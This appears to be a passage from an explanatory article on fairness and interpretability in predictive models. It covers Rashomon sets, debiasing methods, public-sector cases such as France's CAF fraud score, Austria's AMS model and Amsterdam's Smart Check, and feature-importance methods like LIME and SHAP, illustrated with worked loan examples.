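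None of these comparisons includes sparse decision trees or points systems. A points system is a kind of linear model with rounded weights, so the linear column is a rough guide to its accuracy, although splitting age or income into bands can make a points system more accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods, including sparse trees, on 216 datasets, but compared them only with one another. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include default and rearrest, no method was reliably better than the others, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which would do best. A developer therefore has to try several kinds of readable model before concluding that none is accurate enough.

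Another option is to keep the black box and measure how much accuracy is lost when its explanations are used to make predictions. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) does this by turning explanations into predictors. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, and the predictors built from its explanations came close to that. An additive model fitted directly to the outcomes had an AUC of 0.900. The paper also proves that one common type of explanation is the best possible additive summary of a model when the inputs are independent. This guarantee does not apply when the inputs include both a protected attribute and its proxies, because these are not independent.

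### Accuracy and approval gaps at one lender

Benchmarks of this kind measure accuracy but not who gets the loans. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares logistic regression, a linear model, with boosted trees and a neural network on both, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. About 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted within a year.

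The logistic model had an AUC of 0.734 and the neural network 0.792. The neural network ranked 58 more pairs per thousand correctly, which supports lenders who want to keep a complex model. The comparison did not include an EBM, so it is unclear how much of this gap a more accurate interpretable model would have closed. On the credit card data in TabArena, an EBM closed nearly all of a 0.04 gap between a linear model and boosted trees.

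Alcarva measures disparity with the disparate-impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. In the lending example, Model B's approval rates are 10% and 40%, so its ratio is 0.25. By a traditional rule of thumb in American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The ratio of the disadvantaged group's approval rate to the better-off group's was 0.67 for the logistic model and 0.58 for the neural network. The simple model did better on this measure, but its disparity was still large, even though it used no sensitive attribute. Among applicants who would have repaid, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, describes leaving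 out sensitive variables as the long-dominant approach in finance. In this case, leaving them out of an interpretable model did not produce equal treatment.

Alcarva then tried to reduce the disparity by reweighing the data, which raised the ratio to 0.85 at a cost of 1.1 AUC points (0.011). Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training, so that group and outcome are no longer related. Suppose that 450 of 500 borrowers in group 0 repaid, but only 350 of 500 in group 1. Each case gets the weight

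(share of people in its group × share of people with its outcome) / (share with both).

The overall repayment rate is 80%, so someone in group 1 counts as 1.14 people if they repaid (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.35) and 0.67 if they defaulted (0.5 × 0.2 / 0.15). After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 80%. A developer can use these weights to train a readable model or a black box, but needs to know each past borrower's group.

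A second method, adversarial debiasing, trains another model to guess each person's group from the lender's predictions and penalises the lender's model when the guesses are correct. The resulting model had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, making it more accurate and less unequal than the original logistic model. At this lender, correcting for the disparity changed the ratio more than choosing a simple model over a complex one did.

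These figures come from a single lender. The logistic model had a Brier score of 0.162, which is worse than the 0.129 (0.152 × 0.848) it would have got by predicting the average default rate of 15.2% for everyone. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The model therefore ranks applicants usefully but gives poor probabilities, perhaps because its training data contained a higher share of defaulters. The ratio depends on the lender's threshold and could be quite different at another one.

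### Equally accurate models can use different inputs

Alcarva's models differ in accuracy as well as in disparity. But often many models predict almost equally well and still treat people differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set by choosing a type of model, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The set contains every model f of that type for which

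expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε,

where loss is a measure of prediction error. Rudin uses such sets to explain why simple models often do well. If a great many different models fit the data about equally well, it is likely that some of them are simple. By the same reasoning, some may depend much less than others on a protected attribute.

Fisher and colleagues measure this dependence with model reliance. They shuffle an input's values among people at random, so that the input no longer carries any information about the outcome, and divide the model's loss after the shuffle by its loss before. A reliance of 1 means that the loss stays the same, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

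Suppose the lender in the running example has these records of past loans:

| Borrowers | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, district 0 | 400 | 40 |
| Group 0, district 1 | 100 | 45 |
| Group 1, district 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Group 1, district 1 | 400 | 240 |

The lender considers only two rules. The group rule refuses everyone in group 1. It misclassifies 85 defaulters in group 0 and 210 people in group 1 who repaid, an error rate of 29.5%. The district rule refuses everyone in district 1 and misclassifies 305 people, an error rate of 30.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, both rules belong to the Rashomon set.

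Half the borrowers belong to each group, so scrambling group makes the group rule's predictions random and raises its error from 29.5% to 50%. Its reliance on group is therefore 50 / 29.5 = 1.69. The district rule doesn't use group, so its reliance is 1. Model class reliance for group thus runs from 1 to 1.69. A developer who automatically chose the most accurate rule would use group directly to gain one percentage point of accuracy.

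The district rule is hardly a fair alternative, because it approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) suggests recording each good model's reliance on all the inputs together, which would make the problem easier to see. The group rule has a reliance of 1.69 on group and 1 on district, while the district rule has 1 on group and 1.64 on district. Anyone searching the set for a less discriminatory model should therefore compare approval rates as well as reliance on the protected attribute.

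Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which scrambles an input only among people who are alike in the other inputs. If the lender shuffles group within each district, the group rule's error rises to 38.3% instead of 50%, and its reliance on group falls from 1.69 to 1.30. The lower figure measures what group adds beyond the information in district.

Their main application is to the COMPAS dispute. They built models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from the records of 3,373 black and white defendants in Broward County, and kept those with a loss no more than about 10% above the reference model's. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. Every model they kept therefore relied more on age, record and charge than any of them relied on race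 and sex.

This is better evidence than ProPublica's single regression because it covers a whole class of possible surrogates. It is still consistent with anything from no reliance on race and sex to moderate reliance. The two ranges also overlap once sampling error is included, with 95% limits of 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96. The conclusion about COMPAS itself also assumes that at least one of the good imitations relies on race, sex or their unmeasured proxies as much as COMPAS does, which only someone with COMPAS's formula could check. More generally, *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that existing measures of variable importance for Rashomon sets were unstable.

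### When only some people get a readable decision

A developer who cannot find a readable model that is accurate enough for everyone might use one for some people and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, studied such hybrid models. They give an example from the COMPAS data:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no new offence.
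2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no new offence.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

The first three rules are easy to read, but a 22-year-old always goes to the random forest. Groups that differ in age or criminal record will therefore differ in the share of members who get a readable decision. The researchers measure this with the coverage gap, the largest difference between any two groups in the share the readable rules cover. If the rules cover 70% of one group and 40% of another, the gap is 0.3.

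They tested four methods for building hybrids on the COMPAS data, the Adult census data and a larger set of US employment records, with groups based on age, gender and race. For each of ten settings per method, they trained one model on the original data and 1,000 more on random resamples of it, then kept only the models with nearly the best accuracy. These approximate the Rashomon set, since nobody can list every good hybrid.

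Large coverage gaps appeared in nearly all the tests. A few were close to 1, meaning that one group almost always got a readable decision and another almost never did. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. On the COMPAS data, one of the methods generally gave African-American defendants less coverage than other groups. Their lower average age may be part of the reason, since two of the three rules in the example apply only to people aged 30 or older. Investigators may therefore find it hardest to examine decisions about the group most at risk of discrimination.

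The researchers then changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a coverage gap above 0.05 in the training data. The gaps also shrank on new data, while accuracy stayed about the same and the lists grew only slightly longer. Differences in predictions often shrank too. In one COMPAS test, among the models whose rules covered the most people, tightening the limit on the coverage gap between men and women from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced the difference in their predicted reoffending rates from about 0.22 to 0.16. These results support searching among equally accurate models for a less discriminatory one, although the improvement was small or inconsistent in some other tests.

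The limit did not make individual treatment more consistent. Under one hybrid, a defendant might get a decision from a rule that anyone can read and challenge, while another with nearly the same accuracy would use the random forest for the same person.

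## What has reading a simple model revealed in practice?

Public agencies have used readable models on real people for years. The best documented case is in France, where the national family-benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), scores recipients to help its inspectors decide whom to check. The fund's local offices pay 13.8 million households each month. The payments include housing aid, a minimum income, a top-up for low-paid workers and an allowance for disabled adults. Many depend on what people declare about their income and household.

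### The French score and its weights

The score comes from a logistic regression, the kind of model that ProPublica fitted to the COMPAS scores. It estimates the chance that a file contains an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. The fund chose logistic regression because people can follow it, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The fund trains the model on the 6,000 files that inspectors check at random each year, so the training data do not depend on whom earlier scores flagged.

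Each fact about a household has an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of a long overpayment:

odds = base odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated risk. The fund used one version, the 2018 model, from late 2019 until January 2026. These are some of its odds ratios, from CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*:

| Input | Value | Odds ratio | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
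| Household | Couple with children | 1 | 38.1% |
| | Single parent | 1.7 | 18.4% |
| | Woman living alone | 1.2 | 19.0% |
| | Man living alone | 1.1 | 19.6% |
| Nationality | French | 1 | 90.5% |
| | Other EU | 1.1 | 2.0% |
| | Outside the EU | 1.6 | 7.6% |
| Minimum income, last 18 months | None | 1 | 69.6% |
| | 13 months or more | 1.8 | 16.8% |
| Adult disability allowance | No entitlement | 1 | 86.0% |
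| | Paid, income assessed quarterly | 0.5 | 9.3% |
| | Paid, income assessed yearly | 1.1 | 0.7% |
| | Suspended, income assessed quarterly | 0.9 | 3.5% |
| | Suspended, income assessed yearly | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| Household earnings | None | 1 | 31.7% |
| | 6 to 15 times the minimum wage | 1.4 | 20.8% |
| | Over 26 times the minimum wage | 0.3 | 13.0% |

Suppose a French couple with children and no minimum income has an estimated risk of 5%. A single parent from outside the EU who has spent 13 months on the minimum income, but is otherwise identical, has odds 4.9 times as high (1.7 × 1.6 × 1.8), which makes the risk about 20%.

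Anyone reading this table can quickly see that the model used nationality and family situation directly. It also used sex, although the difference between a woman and a man living alone was small.

The table also shows that entitlement to the adult disability allowance usually lowered the score in the 2018 model. It halved the odds for two thirds of those entitled and raised the score only for those with yearly income assessments, about one in twelve. This corrects La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights association that campaigns against the score, which lists disability benefits among the factors that raise it. However, a separate input did raise the score of files with recent changes linked to a move from the minimum income to the disability allowance.

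The effect of single parenthood is harder to read from the model. Its odds ratio of 1.7 has to be combined with others that mostly concern the same families, such as 0.7 for having a child with only one legal parent. Multiplying these two gives 1.19, which is only a slight penalty. But 18.7% of single-parent files in the sample had a long overpayment, against 6.6% for couples with children, so the odds were 3.3 times as high. A logistic regression with a term for each household type reproduces these group averages on its training data. Much of the gap in scores must therefore have come from other inputs, such as months on the minimum income, and a reader who looked only at the odds ratio of 1.7 would have missed this.

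### How often single parents face inspection

In a written parliamentary question of March 2024, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, Couturier wrote that single-parent families made up 36% of checks but 16% of recipients. Couturier attributes the figures to analyses by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the newspaper *Le Monde* and La Quadrature du Net, but does not specify which checks or which year the 36% covers. The question lapsed in June 2024, when the parliamentary term ended.

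The fund's own statisticians have since produced more precise figures. In October 2025 they gave the fund's ethics committee a study of who gets high scores, and opponents of the score filed it in court. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, in *Mémoire en réplique*, the opponents' brief of December 2025, reports these shares for the 2018 model:

| Households | All recipients | Top 5% of scores | Score-based checks, 2024 |
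|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| On the minimum income | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |
| Receiving the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

The 16% matches the figure in the parliamentary question. The 49% is higher than the 36%, perhaps because it counts only the checks that the score prompted. Although the brief comes from one side of a lawsuit, the fund confirms the main figures. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group, reports that single parents make up 43% of people with the top 5% of scores and 49% of those with the top 1%.

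CNAF points out that the score prompted only 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1% of the total. But most of the other 31.5 million checks were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. CNAF also reports that the score accounted for 46% of home visits. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, inspectors on these visits can read any document in the home and question the neighbours.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

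Outsiders could not read the 2018 model for most of the time it was in use. La Quadrature du Net asked for the code, and the fund handed over old versions but withheld the current one. France's commission on access to official documents accepted the refusal because the model could uncover fraud. Like COMPAS, the French score was a black box because it was kept secret.

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the fund's implicit refusal, a month earlier, to stop the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (translated application in Amnesty International, 2024). They included La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International's French branch, a disability association and a lawyers' union. They had to argue largely from the weights of the model's old versions.

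In an opinion to the court on 3 October 2025, the ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, concluded that the fund had not provided enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to protect public money. It also concluded that the fund had not shown the absence of indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net presents this as confirmation of serious discrimination, but in the passages its lawyer quotes, the ombudsman finds only that the fund has failed to justify a disparity that it has a duty to justify.

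Ten more organisations joined the case in November, and in December the claimants filed the internal study. On 15 January 2026 the fund published the code of a new model that was already in use that month. Five days later, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh in *Mémoire en observations*, the fund told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant. That claim is hard to accept, since the study covered all recipients in 2024 and the ethics committee's working group was relying on the same kind of figures.

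La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026. The fund was still using the new model in April, and its annual report on its checks, *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (CNAF, 2026), mentions no judgment. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

### A new model with nearly the same result

The new model combines two models. One has 17 inputs and covers the months before the fund began filling in people's income declarations with data from employers. The other has 11 inputs and covers the months since. A household's score is the average of the two models' scores, weighted by how many of the last 24 months fall in each period.

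This time the fund removed nationality, sex and address before training, along with past inspections and most data on behaviour, such as log-ins to its website. It kept other sensitive inputs only if benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. Disability benefits passed that test, but the fund later dropped them because they did not meet the statistical criteria. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) does not list household type as an input either, so the model no longer has a term for single parents.

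According to the CNAF minutes, single parents still make up 43% of the top 5% of scores in the first of the new models and 40% in the second. Their share was also 43% in the 2018 model, so removing a term with an odds ratio of 1.7 barely changed it.

The published weights suggest why. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh lists them, and many concern low income or family circumstances:

| Input | First model | Second model |
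|---|---|---|
| Could report child maintenance, whether or not it does | 1.9 | not used |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work top-up above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to the minimum income | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Child maintenance is an obvious proxy for being a separated parent. The others are less obvious, and their effect depends on how many single parents receive each benefit and how much they get, which the weights do not show. As with Model B in the lending example, measuring that effect requires comparing the scores with demographic data.

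A published formula can still need explaining. One input sorts households by whether the claimant and any partner work. The working group noticed that 98% of single parents fall into the category "other situations", whether or not they have a job. The group accepted that this category does not penalise single parents directly, because its odds ratio is 1. But it recommended that the fund explain or change the grouping, which was likely to arouse suspicion.

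### The fund's defence

The fund's best argument is that single parents have long overpayments more often. In the random checks, 31% of their files had one, compared with 18% of all files. Because inspectors chose these files at random, earlier targeting can't explain the difference, as it can explain a difference in arrest rates.

The fund also argues that it cannot ignore people's economic situation, because the benefits most prone to error are means-tested. A household with no means-tested benefits has fewer declarations to get wrong. In its view, the only alternative is random selection, which would give everyone the same chance of inspection but find a long overpayment in only 18% of cases. Inspections can also help recipients, since about a quarter of the money the fund corrects is money it owes them.

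The claimants reply that the state made the rules complicated and cannot use the resulting mistakes to justify inspecting poorer people more. They suggest checking people at random or having staff choose targets based on known patterns of serious fraud. Only 7% of score-based checks end in a finding of fraud.

The difference in error rates only partly explains the inspection figures. Single parents have 27% of the long overpayments but undergo 49% of the score-based checks. The rest of the difference comes from how inspectors use the scores. They work down a list from the highest score, and a group with a moderately higher average risk can dominate the top of that list. The working group expected single parents to make up about 50% of checks if the fund inspected the top 1% of households, or 138,000 files, and 40% to 43% if it inspected the top 5%. Their share therefore depends on the number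 of inspections as well as on the weights.

This concentration might still be efficient if the highest-scoring files contain long overpayments most often. The fund could test this by comparing how often score-based checks find long overpayments among single parents and among other households. If the checks found them less often among single parents, the score would be overstating single parents' risk.

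The choice of target also needs a defence. The model looks only for overpayments, although the fund underpays people too. CNAF justifies this by estimating that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, against 10% of underpayments. The working group wanted to know what would happen with a different target, such as overpayments of at least €1,000. Finding out would have required building another model, which the minutes describe as a disproportionate amount of work.

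### Austria's published penalty for women

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a similar model to decide how much help to give job seekers. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018), by Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, describes the model and gives the coefficients of a logistic regression for the chance of finding work in the short term. Being a woman had a coefficient of −0.14, being 50 or older −0.70 and having a health impairment −0.67. Care duties had a coefficient of −0.15 and counted only for women.

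Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For a woman with care duties, the two penalties add up to −0.29, which multiplies her odds by 0.75. If a man's chance were 50%, hers would be 43%. His would stay at 50% even if he had the same care duties. Readers spotted this difference as soon as the formula appeared, and it caused a public row.

The formula alone did not determine who would lose from it. The AMS planned to sort people into groups with high, medium and low chances and to concentrate its more expensive support, such as training, on the middle group. A penalty could help a woman if it moved her from the high group to the middle one, or harm her if it moved her from the middle to the low one. Its effect on women as a whole depended on how many were near each threshold.

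Johannes Kopf, who led the AMS, argued that the model did not discriminate because it only described a labour market that treated women worse. That defence is weak once the agency uses the prediction to ration help. The published formula was also incomplete. The AMS used many variants for different groups of job seekers and disclosed only a small part of them, according to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020). The Austrian data protection authority blocked the planned rollout in August 2020, and the courts were still disputing its order more than three years later.

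### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, whose curves staff could read, and gave it 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims. It left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

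*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes a model that the city trained on about 3,400 past investigations. In tests, it wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighed the training data, much as Alcarva did with loan applications, and the difference shrank.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without finding more problems, and the city abandoned it. Chance may explain part of the reversal, because the number of wrongly flagged people in each group must have been fairly small. Nobody could have predicted the result from the curves, which were the same before and during the pilot. The city discovered it by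 measuring errors by group, and had already decided to stop if the results were bad.

### A fair-looking formula with the wrong target

In all three European cases, the target was at least close to what the agency wanted to know. This was not true of the commercial model that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals used the model to choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex health needs. The model did not use race. Its target was the cost of a patient's care over the coming year, which the developers treated as a measure of how ill the patient would be.

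The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this difference would raise the Black share of the patients chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

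The model predicted cost accurately for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because some Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor or less trust in the health system, and so received less treatment. Because the model used cost as a measure of health, their lower costs made them appear healthier.

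A readable version would have had the same fault. Suppose its main rule was

predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.8 × last year's cost.

Of two equally ill patients, one had $8,000 of treatment last year and the other, who could not get some appointments, had $6,000. The rule scores them at $7,400 and $5,800. Nothing in the rule looks suspicious, because it does not mention race, past cost is a sensible guide to future cost, and a check of predicted against actual costs would show no bias against Black patients. A reader would need to know that equally ill people receive unequal care to recognise the use of cost as the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health, broken down by race.

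They then trained new models on the same inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of patients when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the model repeated the main analysis on its own national data, found the same bias and worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. With the new target, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

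## How can feature-importance scores expose a protected attribute?

The French benefits fund could publish its weights because its model had one weight for each fact about a household. A lender that uses a neural network has no such list of weights, but it can produce feature-importance scores instead. Most methods for producing these scores change an input and measure how the output changes. They differ mainly in what they replace the input with.

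The lender's two models, Model A (3I − 2G) and Model B (3I − 2Z), make good test cases because we know which inputs each one uses. Suppose an auditor can run both models but can't see their formulas, and picks a high-income applicant from group 1 who lives in district 1. The applicant gets a loan score of 1 from both models and is refused, because of group in Model A and because of district in Model B.

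### Removing or shuffling an input

Occlusion removes one input and records the change in the output. In a text, the auditor can replace a word with a blank, but a loan model needs a value for every input, so the auditor has to choose a stand-in. If the stand-in for group is 0, Model A's score rises from 1 to 3, so group had lowered the applicant's score by two points. If the stand-in is the population average of 0.5, the score rises to 2, a difference of one point. The first result compares the applicant with someone in the other group, and the second compares them with an average applicant. Model B's score stays at 1 in both cases, so group gets an importance score of zero.

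Occlusion can miss inputs that duplicate each other. For example, a third model might apply a single two-point penalty to anyone who belongs to group 1, lives in district 1, or both. If an applicant meets both conditions and the auditor sets only one of the inputs to 0, the other still triggers the penalty. Occlusion therefore assigns each input an importance of zero, although together they lower the applicant's score by two points.

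Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by permutation, which means shuffling the feature's values, and they track prediction errors. An auditor without recorded outcomes can count changed decisions instead. Under Model A, shuffling group changes about 250 of the 1,000 decisions, because about half of the 500 high-income applicants receive the other group's value. Under Model B, shuffling group changes no decisions, while shuffling district changes about 250.

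### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input increases slightly. The gradient for group is −2 under Model A and 0 under Model B. Gradients take little computation for neural networks, because one backward calculation through the layers gives the gradient for every input, while occlusion needs a separate run for each. But to calculate gradients this way, the auditor needs access to the network's internal workings, which a company that keeps its model secret will not give.

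Language models represent each word (or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. The auditor has to reduce it to one number, for example by taking the mean or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The mean keeps the direction of the effect but lets opposite entries cancel, so a list with just two entries, 0.3 and −0.3, has a mean of 0. The L2 norm of that list is about 0.42, because squaring removes the signs, which keeps the size of the effect but loses its direction.

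Two common variants also use the input's value. Input × gradient multiplies the input's value by the gradient, giving −2 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 0 under Model A. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one, in case the gradient at the real input is unrepresentative.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near a single case. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), creates many altered versions of the case, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to the versions closest to the original. It then finds the linear model g that minimises

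Σᵤ π(u) × (f(u) − g(u))² + Ω(g).

Here u is an altered version of the case, and the sum runs over all the altered versions. f(u) is the black box's output for u, and g(u) is the linear model's. Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs. The weight π(u) is usually exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between u and the original case, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the importance scores.

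Suppose the auditor applies LIME to Model A's decisions, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and ignores the penalty. A version's weight is halved for each input changed. District makes no difference, so the table omits it.

| Version of the applicant | Decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| High income, group 1 (the real case) | 0 | 1 |
| High income, group 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Low income, group 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
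| Low income, group 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best linear fit is 0.44 + 0.33I − 0.67G. Group counts for twice as much as income, which makes sense because changing group alone would get this applicant the loan. If all four versions had equal weight, the coefficients would be 0.5 and −0.5, so the result depends on σ. In practice, it also depends on which versions the program happens to generate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty, among others.

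LIME is a surrogate, but it avoids the error of the auditor who mistook Model B's use of district for use of group. It can vary group and district separately, so it gives group a coefficient of zero under Model B.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players according to what each adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to bring several kinds of importance score into one framework, which they called SHAP. The Shapley value of input i is

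φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

F is the set of all inputs, and S is a set of inputs that does not include i. The sum runs over every such S, including the empty set. |S| and |F| are the sizes of the two sets, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is what i adds at that point.

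The function v(S) gives the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. In the version that Grabowicz and colleagues use, the known inputs keep the applicant's values, and the program fills in the others from people drawn at random from the population. For the applicant from group 1, Model A gives these averages:

| Known inputs | Average loan score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Income | 2 |
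| Group | −0.5 |
| Income and group | 1 |

Income adds 1.5 whether it comes before group (from 0.5 to 2) or after it (from −0.5 to 1). Group subtracts 1 in either position, and district never changes the score. Together with the starting point of 0.5, these values add up to the applicant's score: 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1. Under Model B, the starting point and income's value are the same, but district subtracts 1 and group adds 0.

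The first result shows the auditor that Model A uses group directly and that this lowers the applicant's score. The value is −1 rather than −2 because it compares the applicant with the average person, and half the population receives the same penalty. The second result shows that district lowered the score and group was not used. It does not establish whether district is a proxy, and neither does reading Model B's formula.

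The order in which inputs are added matters for the third model, which applies a single 2-point penalty to applicants in group 1 or district 1. The penalty applies to 60% of applicants, so it lowers the average score by 1.2 points. For an applicant in both group 1 and district 1, whichever input is added first lowers the score by a further 0.8, and the other then changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of −0.4, whereas occlusion gives zero.

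Lundberg and Lee's case for Shapley values is a uniqueness proof, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out. It concerns methods that divide an output among the inputs by addition. Only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The values add up to the output.
- An input that already has its reference value gets zero.
- If one model depends on an input at least as much as another does, whatever else is known, the input's value is at least as high.

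The proof takes v as given, though, and v can be defined in several ways. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee originally filled in the unknown inputs based on what the known inputs imply about them. That version can assign importance to an input that the model never uses.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets grows from 8 with three inputs to more than a billion with 30. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets, as KernelSHAP does with a weighted linear regression, or use shortcuts that work only for one type of model, such as linear models.

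A Shapley value for the loan score does not show whether the input changed the decision. For a low-income member of group 1 under Model A, group again gets −1, but the lender would refuse this person in either group. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that the size of importance scores failed to identify the hiring decisions that bias had changed. The paper's own method is to change the protected inputs and their proxies and observe the effect, with importance scores used only to explain the results.

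### From one applicant to a population

One refused applicant tells an auditor little about how a model treats a group. The next step is to calculate Shapley values for everyone and average them. Averages over the whole population are no use, because each input's values sum to zero. The auditor can either ignore the signs, which gives group an average size of 1 under Model A, or average within each group:

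| | Model A, group 0 | Model A, group 1 | Model B, group 0 | Model B, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| District | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average loan score | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The differences between columns add up to the gap in average loan scores. Under Model B the gap is 1.2 points, and all of it comes from the district penalty, which falls more heavily on group 1. The size of that difference can't be calculated from the formula 3I − 2Z alone.

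Grabowicz and colleagues define a more direct measure, the marginal direct effect:

MDE = average of f(X, G = 1) − f(X, G = 0).

X is every input except group. The MDE is the controlled direct effect averaged over the population. Under Model A, the MDE on the loan score is −2. The MDE on approvals is −0.5, because being in group 1 changes the decision from approval to rejection for every high-income applicant and does not change it for anyone else.

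An older measure, the natural direct effect, averages over a single group's inputs when group membership affects those inputs, and over everyone's inputs when the two are only correlated. An auditor usually can't tell which case applies, but the MDE is the same in both.

### What fairness training does to the other inputs

Grabowicz and colleagues used the MDE and Shapley values to examine models that developers had already tried to make fair. They trained logistic regressions on artificial data, so they knew what determined the outcome. In one experiment, as in the loan example, a model trained without the protected attribute relied more on another input the more closely that input correlated with the attribute.

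In a second experiment, the outcome depended on only one input, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. Another input had no effect on the outcome. Models trained with methods that limit the differences between groups relied on the irrelevant input, and did so more heavily the more closely it tracked the protected attribute. Using the relevant input widens the gap between groups, so the limit restricts how much a model can use it. The irrelevant input can offset that gap, which lets the model use the relevant one more and predict better. A lender using such a model could, for example, award points for a postcode that has no effect on repayment.

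Reweighing, the method that raised the approval ratio in Alcarva's study, left the model using the protected attribute directly. In the second experiment, where the training data contained no discrimination, this direct use amounted to discrimination in the opposite direction.

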